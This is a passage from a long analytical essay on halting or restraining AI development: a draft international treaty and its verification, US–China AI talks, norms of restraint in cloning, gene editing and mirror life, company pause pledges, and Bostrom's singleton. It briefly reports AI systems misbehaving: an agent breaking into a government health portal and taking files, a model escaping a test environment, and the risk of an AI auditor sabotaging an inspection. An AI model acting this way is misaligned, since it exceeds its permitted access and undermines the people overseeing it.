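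The draft also leaves the chips in place, so a country might withdraw from the agreement and keep them. If it had 100,000 H100s in monitored data centres, it could reach 10^24 operations in under six hours and 10^26 in a little over three weeks. Other countries would see the inspectors leave but would have very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they rejected this option because it would also end the use of existing AI. In the terms of Powell's model, they accepted the possibility of a large, sudden shift in power to make the agreement more attractive.

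### Why research is harder to inspect

Because of the threefold fall each year, the draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. An example of the second kind is research into training a model across many small, scattered groups of chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's first author, examines how inspectors would enforce such a ban. It reports a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than 8 H100s, or about 10^21 operations. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". They are also legal under the draft, which allows 16 chips and ten times as many operations without permission. The draft's limits on computation would therefore not have stopped about half of these innovations,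 and halting them would have depended entirely on the research ban.

Inspectors do have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers have to run larger tests, which are easier to detect. Few people have the skills for this work. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate, within a range from a few thousand (only technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer). Making the research a crime would also drive away most investors and staff, and Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithms improved in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would mean that reducing the computation needed a hundredfold took about 42 years instead of about four.

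That calculation assumes people do the research. Leading companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all of it by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project could then copy its AI researchers, and small models could run on ordinary computers. But inspectors could watch an AI system constantly without raising the legal and moral objections they would face if they watched a person that way.

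Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing a research ban, though he classes five of them as supporting steps rather than verification in the usual sense. Eight target secret projects. One is to reward whistleblowers, for which the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme is a good precedent. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower in a dictatorship may need asylum for their whole family more than money. Inspectors could also interview researchers, run sting operations, or obtain international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever requested one. Scher also includes lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not found them reliable for screening.

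Another twelve measures apply to organisations that declare themselves, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work there full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found banned research, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. But inspectors would need proof that the system had read all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the inspection. Five more measures cover the use of declared chips, and the last three are meant to stop the spread of algorithms and of AI systems that can do research.

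Scher admits that some of the measures are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. He also leaves open which research governments should ban. This is a serious gap, because a method that makes a medical model more efficient may also improve general models. Inspectors can't enforce a ban that nobody has defined, and a broad ban would make much of computer science suspect. Secret research could also violate the agreement, as the Soviet Biopreparat program violated the ban on biological weapons. Inspectors could make such research smaller and riskier for those involved, but they would probably not find all of it.

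### Companies, downloadable models and countries outside

The draft would bind states, and each state would have to enforce its limits on the people and companies under its jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could keep selling access to their existing models but would have to stop researching more capable ones. Scher and colleagues leave the penalties to each country, and Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison.

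Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, are harder to control because no government can recall copies already on private computers. The limit of 10^23 operations on further training applies to these models too, but 16 unmonitored chips could perform that many in about five months. The agreement would therefore do more to prevent the release of stronger open models than to control those already in circulation.

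Delay makes a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wanted one before anyone trained a model that could automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. A year later, AI systems do a growing share of the leading companies' research. Scher's list therefore includes measures the group had hoped to avoid, such as monitoring what models produce and restricting chips to approved models.

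Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The draft treaty would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any country that stayed out. A country that tried to build superintelligence would first face sanctions, then any other measures members chose to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. States might also use sabotage instead of a treaty, but under this draft it would be a last resort for enforcement.

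Scher and colleagues borrow much of the structure of their draft agreement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The world has lived with these four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues believe that it could not live with even one country that built superintelligence, so their agreement would have to work far better than the treaty has.

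### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start new talks, as CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) recounts.

In September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. They discussed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House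 on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. These positions fit each country's place in the race, since the leader has more to lose than the follower from rules that slow everyone down.

Each government then published its own short statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American version, the two countries "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November", and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese version is nearly the same, but it puts the next exchange "in November" and uses "AI" where the American version uses "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

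Neither statement sets any limits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. Neither government has published anything that would settle whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing. By mid-November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

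Accounts also differ on whether the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who chairs the Asia Society, told CCTV that as far as he knew it was already running. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said a month later that the two countries were still setting it up.

In the same speech, on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow development. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, had proposed a more ambitious agenda in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, in which negotiators would agree on what counts as a serious loss of control, how soon a country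 must report one, and what should happen if it doesn't.

Public sources do not make clear whether the November session took place. In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to other departments. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as scheduled for that month. If the talks in New York count as part of the dialogue, the two governments have held at least one session, which took place before either announced that the dialogue existed.

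### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" could start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack.

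The official Chinese account is weaker still. According to the state news agency Xinhua's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more, guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. The two governments may have understood the conversation differently, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise that part. Neither has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* nine days after the meeting.

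Human involvement can also mean very little. CCTV retold an American report about a US patrol at sea that prepared to board a merchant ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked again and discovered that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. People were involved at every stage, yet the patrol nearly boarded the ship. The officer caught the mistake by having the time and authority to check, and a useful rule would have to guarantee both.

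### How far the agreed steps are from the draft

| Subject | MIRI draft | United States and China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | Banned | No limit |
| Training runs | Illegal above 10^24 operations | No limit, but a plan to exchange testing methods |
| Chips | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | No joint count |
| Research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | No limit |
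| Inspections | International inspectors and national intelligence | None |
| Violations | Sanctions, then disruption | No agreed penalty |

The Shenzhen understanding doesn't fit in this table because it concerns how armies use AI, not how capable AI becomes. Both countries could honour it and still race to superintelligence. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the week of the summit, his government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

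The steps agreed so far do not bind companies, but they could affect them indirectly if the American government required American laboratories to report incidents so that it could pass on the warnings. Countries outside the dialogue have no duties under it and no right to receive alerts.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders, have produced slightly more written agreement. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to discuss these weapons in Geneva. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principles are not binding, and the United States and Russia have opposed binding rules.

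The Geneva talks have produced a common text, whereas Washington and Beijing each published their own. The US-China dialogue has the advantage that only two governments need to agree. But if that dialogue took 13 years, the time since the Geneva mandate, the computation needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million at the rate in the table on algorithms.

A 1995 protocol to the convention behind the Geneva talks prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for banning something before it is in wide use. The protocol protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas governments expect AI to bring them wealth and power.

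### Do small steps lead to limits?

Scher and colleagues see no political will for their full agreement, so they propose a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before something goes wrong. During an emergency, officials who have never spoken to each other will find it hard to judge whether a warning is honest.

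The Moscow–Washington hotline is the usual precedent. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how slowly the two governments exchanged messages, and by August 1963 they had a direct telegraph link. That month they also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

The same history supports the opposite view, that small steps can take the place of limits. The treaty of 1963 ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the pressure for a complete ban eased. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has never come into force. The world's nuclear arsenals roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. The hotline made an accidental war less likely but did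 not slow the building of weapons.

An incident channel for AI could have the same effect. It would let both governments tell worried voters that they were managing the danger, and each would feel a little safer racing. Abiri calls the channel a good first step but notes that it only works after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which suggests that this will be difficult.

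A small step probably helps only if it produces something that a later limit would need. A shared definition of a serious loss of control would qualify, because negotiators could use it to decide which models to restrict. Common tests of dangerous abilities or a first exchange of figures on chips would also qualify. The Shenzhen understanding provides nothing of this kind, though it may be worth having in itself.

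The talks could also reassure the two sides less than their supporters hope. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who valued the talks partly because they would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose as little as possible.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published list of the incidents each side must report would be a modest result, but it would be the first part of these talks that outsiders could check.

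## Norms of restraint that no one enforces

Scientists and companies sometimes refuse to build something even though governments have not agreed to limit it. A norm of restraint is a group's shared expectation that members will not do something they could do, and that the others will think worse of anyone who does. A law differs because officials can punish whoever breaks it, and a treaty differs because the states that signed it can hold one another to its wording. Lack of interest can look just like a norm from outside, since a product may be missing only because nobody wants to make it.

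Norms need no inspectors, so they avoid the trade-off between transparency and security, and they can cover work that inspectors would struggle to find, such as research into AI algorithms on a home computer. Their value to unaugmented humans depends on whether the restraint lasts once an actor would gain by breaking them.

### What keeps people to a norm

Reputation matters wherever people need one another's cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. He is praising his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. It would weaken if AI systems took over the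 research, because companies would then need fewer recruits.

A profession can also impose penalties, such as when a medical society expels a member, a journal refuses a paper or a university dismisses a researcher. Funders can stop a project that needs years of salaries and expensive equipment. Some acts horrify people so much that they never weigh the benefits. Norms are also easier to keep when breaking them would bring little gain.

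These norms don't restrain everyone. A founder with private money, for example, doesn't need a research grant. The Raelians, a religious movement that wanted to clone people as a route to immortality, set up their own company to do it.

### Telling a norm from lack of interest

Suppose an observer thinks that a norm and lack of interest are equally likely to explain why nobody uses a technology. She learns nothing from the years in which the technology doesn't work, because nobody would use it in either case. Once it works, she expects restraint to continue with probability 0.9 if there is a norm and 0.2 if there isn't. If restraint does continue, the odds in favour of a norm rise from even to 4.5 to 1.

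Other signs can help before that point. A norm is probably at work if people who had the skill and desire to do something gave it up, if those who went ahead hid it, or if a similar activity thrives where no norm forbids it.

Human cloning passes the last of these tests. Companies clone pets and livestock for paying customers, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Yet thirty years after Dolly's birth, nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. The method's poor results may explain this just as well as a norm would, since few parents would accept such odds even if no norm existed. *Protecting the Endangered Human*, by the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), reported that only 3–5% of attempts in animals led to a successful pregnancy, and that about a third of the clones died shortly before or after birth.

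No worldwide treaty explains the restraint. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations, but in November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

### A treaty to preserve the human species

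Annas, Andrews and Isasi wanted a treaty that covered genetic changes as well as cloning. Under their draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", states would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with embryos, eggs or sperm that had undergone intentional heritable changes. States could not opt out of individual articles. The scholars left the details of enforcement for later, but they wanted to create two new international crimes and a monitoring body that would publicly denounce likely offenders.

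The draft would not ban embryo selection, drugs, implants, AI or laboratory research on embryos, so it would protect unaugmented humans from only one of the ways others might pull ahead.

Annas and colleagues thought the danger to the children was enough to justify a treaty. That argument would no longer hold if editing became safe, so they added a second argument about conflict. They argued that successful editing would produce a new species or subspecies of "posthumans", who would probably regard ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might anticipate this and kill the posthumans first. They concluded that experiments that could alter the human species were potential weapons of mass destruction.

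The fear of a first strike is a version of the commitment problem, with ordinary people as the side losing power. But the argument needs two distinct groups, and Bostrom replied in 2005 that a continuum of people with different enhancements was more likely. The small gains now available from embryo selection support his view. Slavery is also a poor guide to what differences in ability lead to, since people have enslaved others who were just as able as themselves but lacked legal protection and the power to resist. Describing edited children as a threat to the species could itself encourage violence against them, although the draft's preamble expresses concern for their rights.

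Gregory Stock, who favoured genetic enhancement, objected that nobody could enforce such a treaty, because every country would gain by breaking it and capturing the market for enhancement. In the 24 years since, no country has openly built that market. This is only weak evidence against his objection, because there has been no reliable product to sell.

### Gene-edited babies

By the end of the 1990s, most bioethicists, governments and international organisations agreed that nobody should make heritable changes to human beings, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Right to Design Babies*. They reached this consensus before anyone could make such changes. The argument reopened in 2015, when scientists first used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos in the laboratory.

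In December 2015 an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The statement did not define this consensus or name anyone to judge when it existed.

He Jiankui went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. The children had little to gain, because clinics can already prevent a father's infection from reaching a child by washing his sperm. A norm without inspectors depends on people who learn of a planned violation to speak up. Several American scientists knew of He's plans, and some urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm.

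After He Jiankui announced the births of gene-edited babies in 2018, scientists around the world condemned him and his university dismissed him. China's guidelines against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. The norm had failed to prevent the births, but his secrecy and the reaction suggest that it was real. It may also have discouraged the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who announced in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and no birth is known to have followed.

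Laws now require much of the restraint. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counted more than 50 countries whose laws and regulations required it, including 29 that had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty on human rights and medicine. In the United States, a clause that Congress first added to the budget in 2015 prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The norm matters most where no such laws exist and when countries decide whether to keep the ones they have.

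In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat living patients and could lose public trust if someone else's experiment produced sick children, so restraint served their own interests. Later that year Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Origin Genomics has a similar aim. As of late 2026, the companies say publicly that safety research comes first, and none is known to have started a pregnancy. A company that wanted to move sooner could look for a special jurisdiction with looser rules.

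Private investment weakens the norm because the companies it funds don't need public grants. But the expected gain from editing is still low, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing their embryos and choosing an unaffected one. The norm will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe enough to offer advantages that selection cannot.

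### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so these defences might not work against it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops.

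In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science*. They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should try unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for it. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had held an American government grant for work towards a mirror cell and had given up that work. Her decision is better evidence of a norm than the absence of cloned children, because she had the skill and the desire to continue.

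Donors have since paid for discussions through a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Scientists met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and at the University of Manchester in 2025. The British government's science office published a briefing on the risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror organisms. Researchers still disagree about how far the research should go. Mirror-image proteins could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but a machine for producing them in bulk would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

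The norm against creating mirror organisms has more to support it than the norm on embryo editing. The work would take large teams many years, so funders can block it. Most of the medical benefits require only mirror molecules, not living mirror organisms. No country could expect to protect its own people from a mirror plague, so a laboratory would gain nothing worthwhile by building the organism first. In this case, the most advanced actors and unaugmented humans share an interest in restraint.

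But the norm has not yet been tested, because breaking it has never been easy. If better tools let a small group build a mirror cell in a year, funders could no longer prevent it, and one reckless group would be enough to cause the disaster.

### Pledges to pause AI development

AI companies have also promised restraint before they needed it. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. A model at the third of the policy's danger levels would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic could train such a model only if it could keep the model from criminals, and could sell it only if testers found no risk of catastrophe.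 A footnote added that dangerous models at other companies would not make dangerous models at Anthropic acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that the company was adopting it unilaterally. Others followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

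Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In 2025, OpenAI similarly allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

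Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) added that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company acting alone could provide the protection against the most capable state hackers that the higher levels might require. Williams and Freund note that a company that must pause when it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to declare it.

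The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes delay depend largely on competitors. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
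| All relevant rivals have strong safety measures | To match them, delaying if necessary |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No specific delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

This is how a cautious player behaves in a stag hunt, holding back only if the others do. Anthropic's argument is sound up to a point, since a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in front. But the third row describes a race, when a pledge is most needed. The first two rows also require good evidence about rivals' progress and safety, much of which companies keep secret.

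Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but on balance they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes more about its risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless.

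The pledge did change what Anthropic did. The company built filters against biological and chemical misuse to comply with it, and switched on its third level of protection in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such safety plans, but have not made the duty to stop part of the law.

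In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a delay to the model's release, with limits on employees' use. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. The gap between those figures gives a rough idea of how much delay the company will accept on its own.

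### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, said in October 2026 that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model for anyone to download. It did not want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

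*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

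The public gained less than Moonshot gave up. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival model that anyone can download, scored 85.7% on the same test. If these two were the best downloadable models at hacking, Moonshot's restraint lowered the highest available score by 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%, while lowering Moonshot's own score by 9.5 points. It also put Moonshot behind DeepSeek on a test where it would otherwise have led. Once another company releases a model that scores above 90.5%, the cuts will no longer limit what a determined attacker can download.

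Moonshot probably lost little business. It kept the general coding data, and the model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Some customers will miss the hacking skills, because people who defend old software also need to find its flaws.

It is also hard to tell whether a norm led to the cuts. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington, and Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment. A company that expected a law might have made the same cuts regardless of what its peers thought.

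### Showing restraint to a rival

Even sincere restraint will not calm a race unless rivals believe in it. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them as states. A rival that was not convinced might attack first out of fear.

Spending money is a poor way for a leader to show good intentions. Suppose a peaceful leader gains 10 if its rival doesn't attack, while an aggressive leader gains 50 because it can wait and then dominate the rival. A peaceful leader would pay up to 10 to reassure the rival, but an aggressive one would pay that too, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of leader it faces. A deposit of 60 that the leader forfeits only if it turns on its rival works better. The peaceful leader gets the deposit back and still gains 10, while the aggressive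 one would lose 10 by turning on its rival.

Even this may fail, because fast growth weakens such a deposit, as it does in a treaty. Patell and Guest add that the leader may change. A sincere president can lose the next election, or may become more aggressive once domination is possible. Public promises may also fail, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a country that dominates the world has less need for a good reputation.

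Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the November delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors reward restraint, a careless company could profit from imitating it. A more demanding test of restraint would be whether a company keeps delaying after a rival has overtaken it.

A more convincing approach is to give up the ability to do harm. Moonshot's cuts are a small example, and outsiders can test the published model. But Moonshot also trained the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks, and publishing the weaker model does not show what happened to the stronger one. Rivals would also need to know that no other systems were hidden and that later models would have the same limits. The same gaps in verification weaken warhead checks and treaty bots.

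The United States may not need to reassure a rival completely to avoid being attacked. Suppose the rival puts the chance that AI can give one country total dominance at 0.8, the chance that the United States will get there first at 0.8, and the chance that it would then destroy the rival at 0.7. Multiplying these gives the rival's estimate of the chance that it will be destroyed this way, about 0.45. If the rival would attack only when that estimate is above 0.3, the United States has to bring the 0.7 down to below 0.47. If the rival were certain that dominance was possible and that the United States would get there first, the 0.7 would have to fall below 0.3. Restraint is therefore easiest to demonstrate early, while rivals still doubt that anyone can dominate them.

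None of this helps the farmers in the valley, because nobody needs to reassure people who can't attack.

### When one defector is enough

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how riots spread that can also describe how norms break down. Suppose ten laboratories all observe a norm of restraint. The first will break it whatever the others do, the second will break it if one other has, the third if two have, and so on. All ten end up breaking it. If the second laboratory instead waits for two others, the first still breaks the norm but nobody follows. The two groups would have looked almost identical beforehand, so it is hard to tell how strong a norm is until somebody breaks it.

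A single defector can end a norm if someone else is only waiting for an example. That is more likely if the defector visibly gains, escapes punishment and leaves those who hold back worse off. He Jiankui gained nothing and went to prison, and no other clinic lost patients to him. The AI companies are much closer to the first group of laboratories. Anthropic's 2024 exception let it lower its safeguards after a single competitor had gone ahead without them, and a company that holds back may quickly lose customers.

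Embryo editing could move in the same direction. If one clinic produced healthy children with a clear advantage at school, other parents would feel that refusing put their own children at a disadvantage, and other clinics would lose business by saying no. A norm that had been easy to keep for decades might then collapse within a few years. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in 2021, when no clinic depended on the procedure for business.

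## A single authority that sets the limits

If one laboratory can end a norm by breaking it, someone may need the power to stop that laboratory wherever it works. Nick Bostrom's singleton, a single power at the top of the world order, could do that. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom writes that it could block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land.

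A world government is one kind of singleton, unless there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A dominant state is not a singleton. In the 1990s the United States had no military equal, but it could not set taxes in France or stop China from growing. The council in MIRI's draft agreement would not be a singleton either, because a leading member could withdraw and keep its chips. A singleton does not need a president or capital city. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

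### Why a ban would not be enough

Bostrom starts from the possibility that competition favours agents without the traits people value, as in his scenarios of mindless and joyless workers. He finds no strong reason to believe this or to rule it out, and asks what would follow if it were true. For the farmers in the valley, the trait at stake is living without augmentation. Keeping it will lower their income once their augmented neighbours do the same work better, though the growth of the Amish shows that their population need not shrink.

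It would be hard to stop the more competitive agents from arising, although that is the obvious remedy. Bostrom thinks error-checking could prevent accidental changes when minds copy themselves. But minds also change as they learn and combine abilities in new ways, and nobody could foresee every result. A government that wanted to be sure of preventing such agents would have to forbid experiments and freeze society. Some people alive today would also copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

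When minds can be copied quickly, even a few that evade a ban are a serious problem. If a mind's copies doubled in number every month, there would be more than 8 billion after 33 months. If a ban stopped 999 of every 1,000 such minds, the rest would reach the same total only about ten months later.

This argument is good for software but weaker for enhanced people, because their children take about twenty years to grow up. It also applies less to a temporary halt, such as MIRI's, than to a permanent ban. Bostrom accepts bans in a supporting role, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

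### Taxing the winners

Even if such agents will arise anyway, a government can change what makes them successful. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river loses its advantage once the fine exceeds the saving. Bostrom would tax minds that outsource their thinking and subsidise those that don't. He prefers this to a ban because outsourcing may be the best way to do many jobs, and a tax would still allow it where it brings the greatest returns. The tax would have to be high enough for the subsidised minds to keep thriving.

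The earlier example of human wealth growing at 3% a year and advanced actors' wealth at 30% gives an idea of the cost. To keep the human share of all wealth at h, a government has to tax advanced actors' wealth each year at a rate of

(0.30 − 0.03) × h

and pay the proceeds to humans. Both groups then grow at the same rate. The last column below compares their economy with an untaxed rival that starts at the same size and grows at 30%.

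| Human share to maintain | Yearly tax on advanced actors' wealth | Growth of both groups | Rival's relative size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24.3% | 5.7% | 500 times |
| 50% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 27 times |
| 10% | 2.7% | 27.3% | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 0.27% | 29.7% | 1.06 times |

Keeping humans as owners of nearly everything would use up most of the growth. But a tax of about a quarter of a percent could keep a community's share of all wealth at 1%. A tenant farmer also needs a constant share if land prices rise as fast as total wealth.

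Bostrom doubts that a free market could do this without a tax, even though people who value whole minds, or farmed valleys, could pay for them. His first reason is that property rights may fail, because powerful agents can rob weaker ones or persuade a government to write unfair laws. Even perfect property rights would not cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. His second reason is that values drift. If a tenth of each generation leaves the valley and nobody joins, couples need at least 2.2 children on average to keep the community's numbers steady.

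The third is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 a year to keep the valley farmed, and protecting it costs $50 million. They would all gain if each paid $50, but one person's $50 makes no visible difference, so each is tempted to let the others pay. The same problem arises among ordinary people, and it is the usual argument for funding parks through taxes.

### Does the authority have to cover the whole world?

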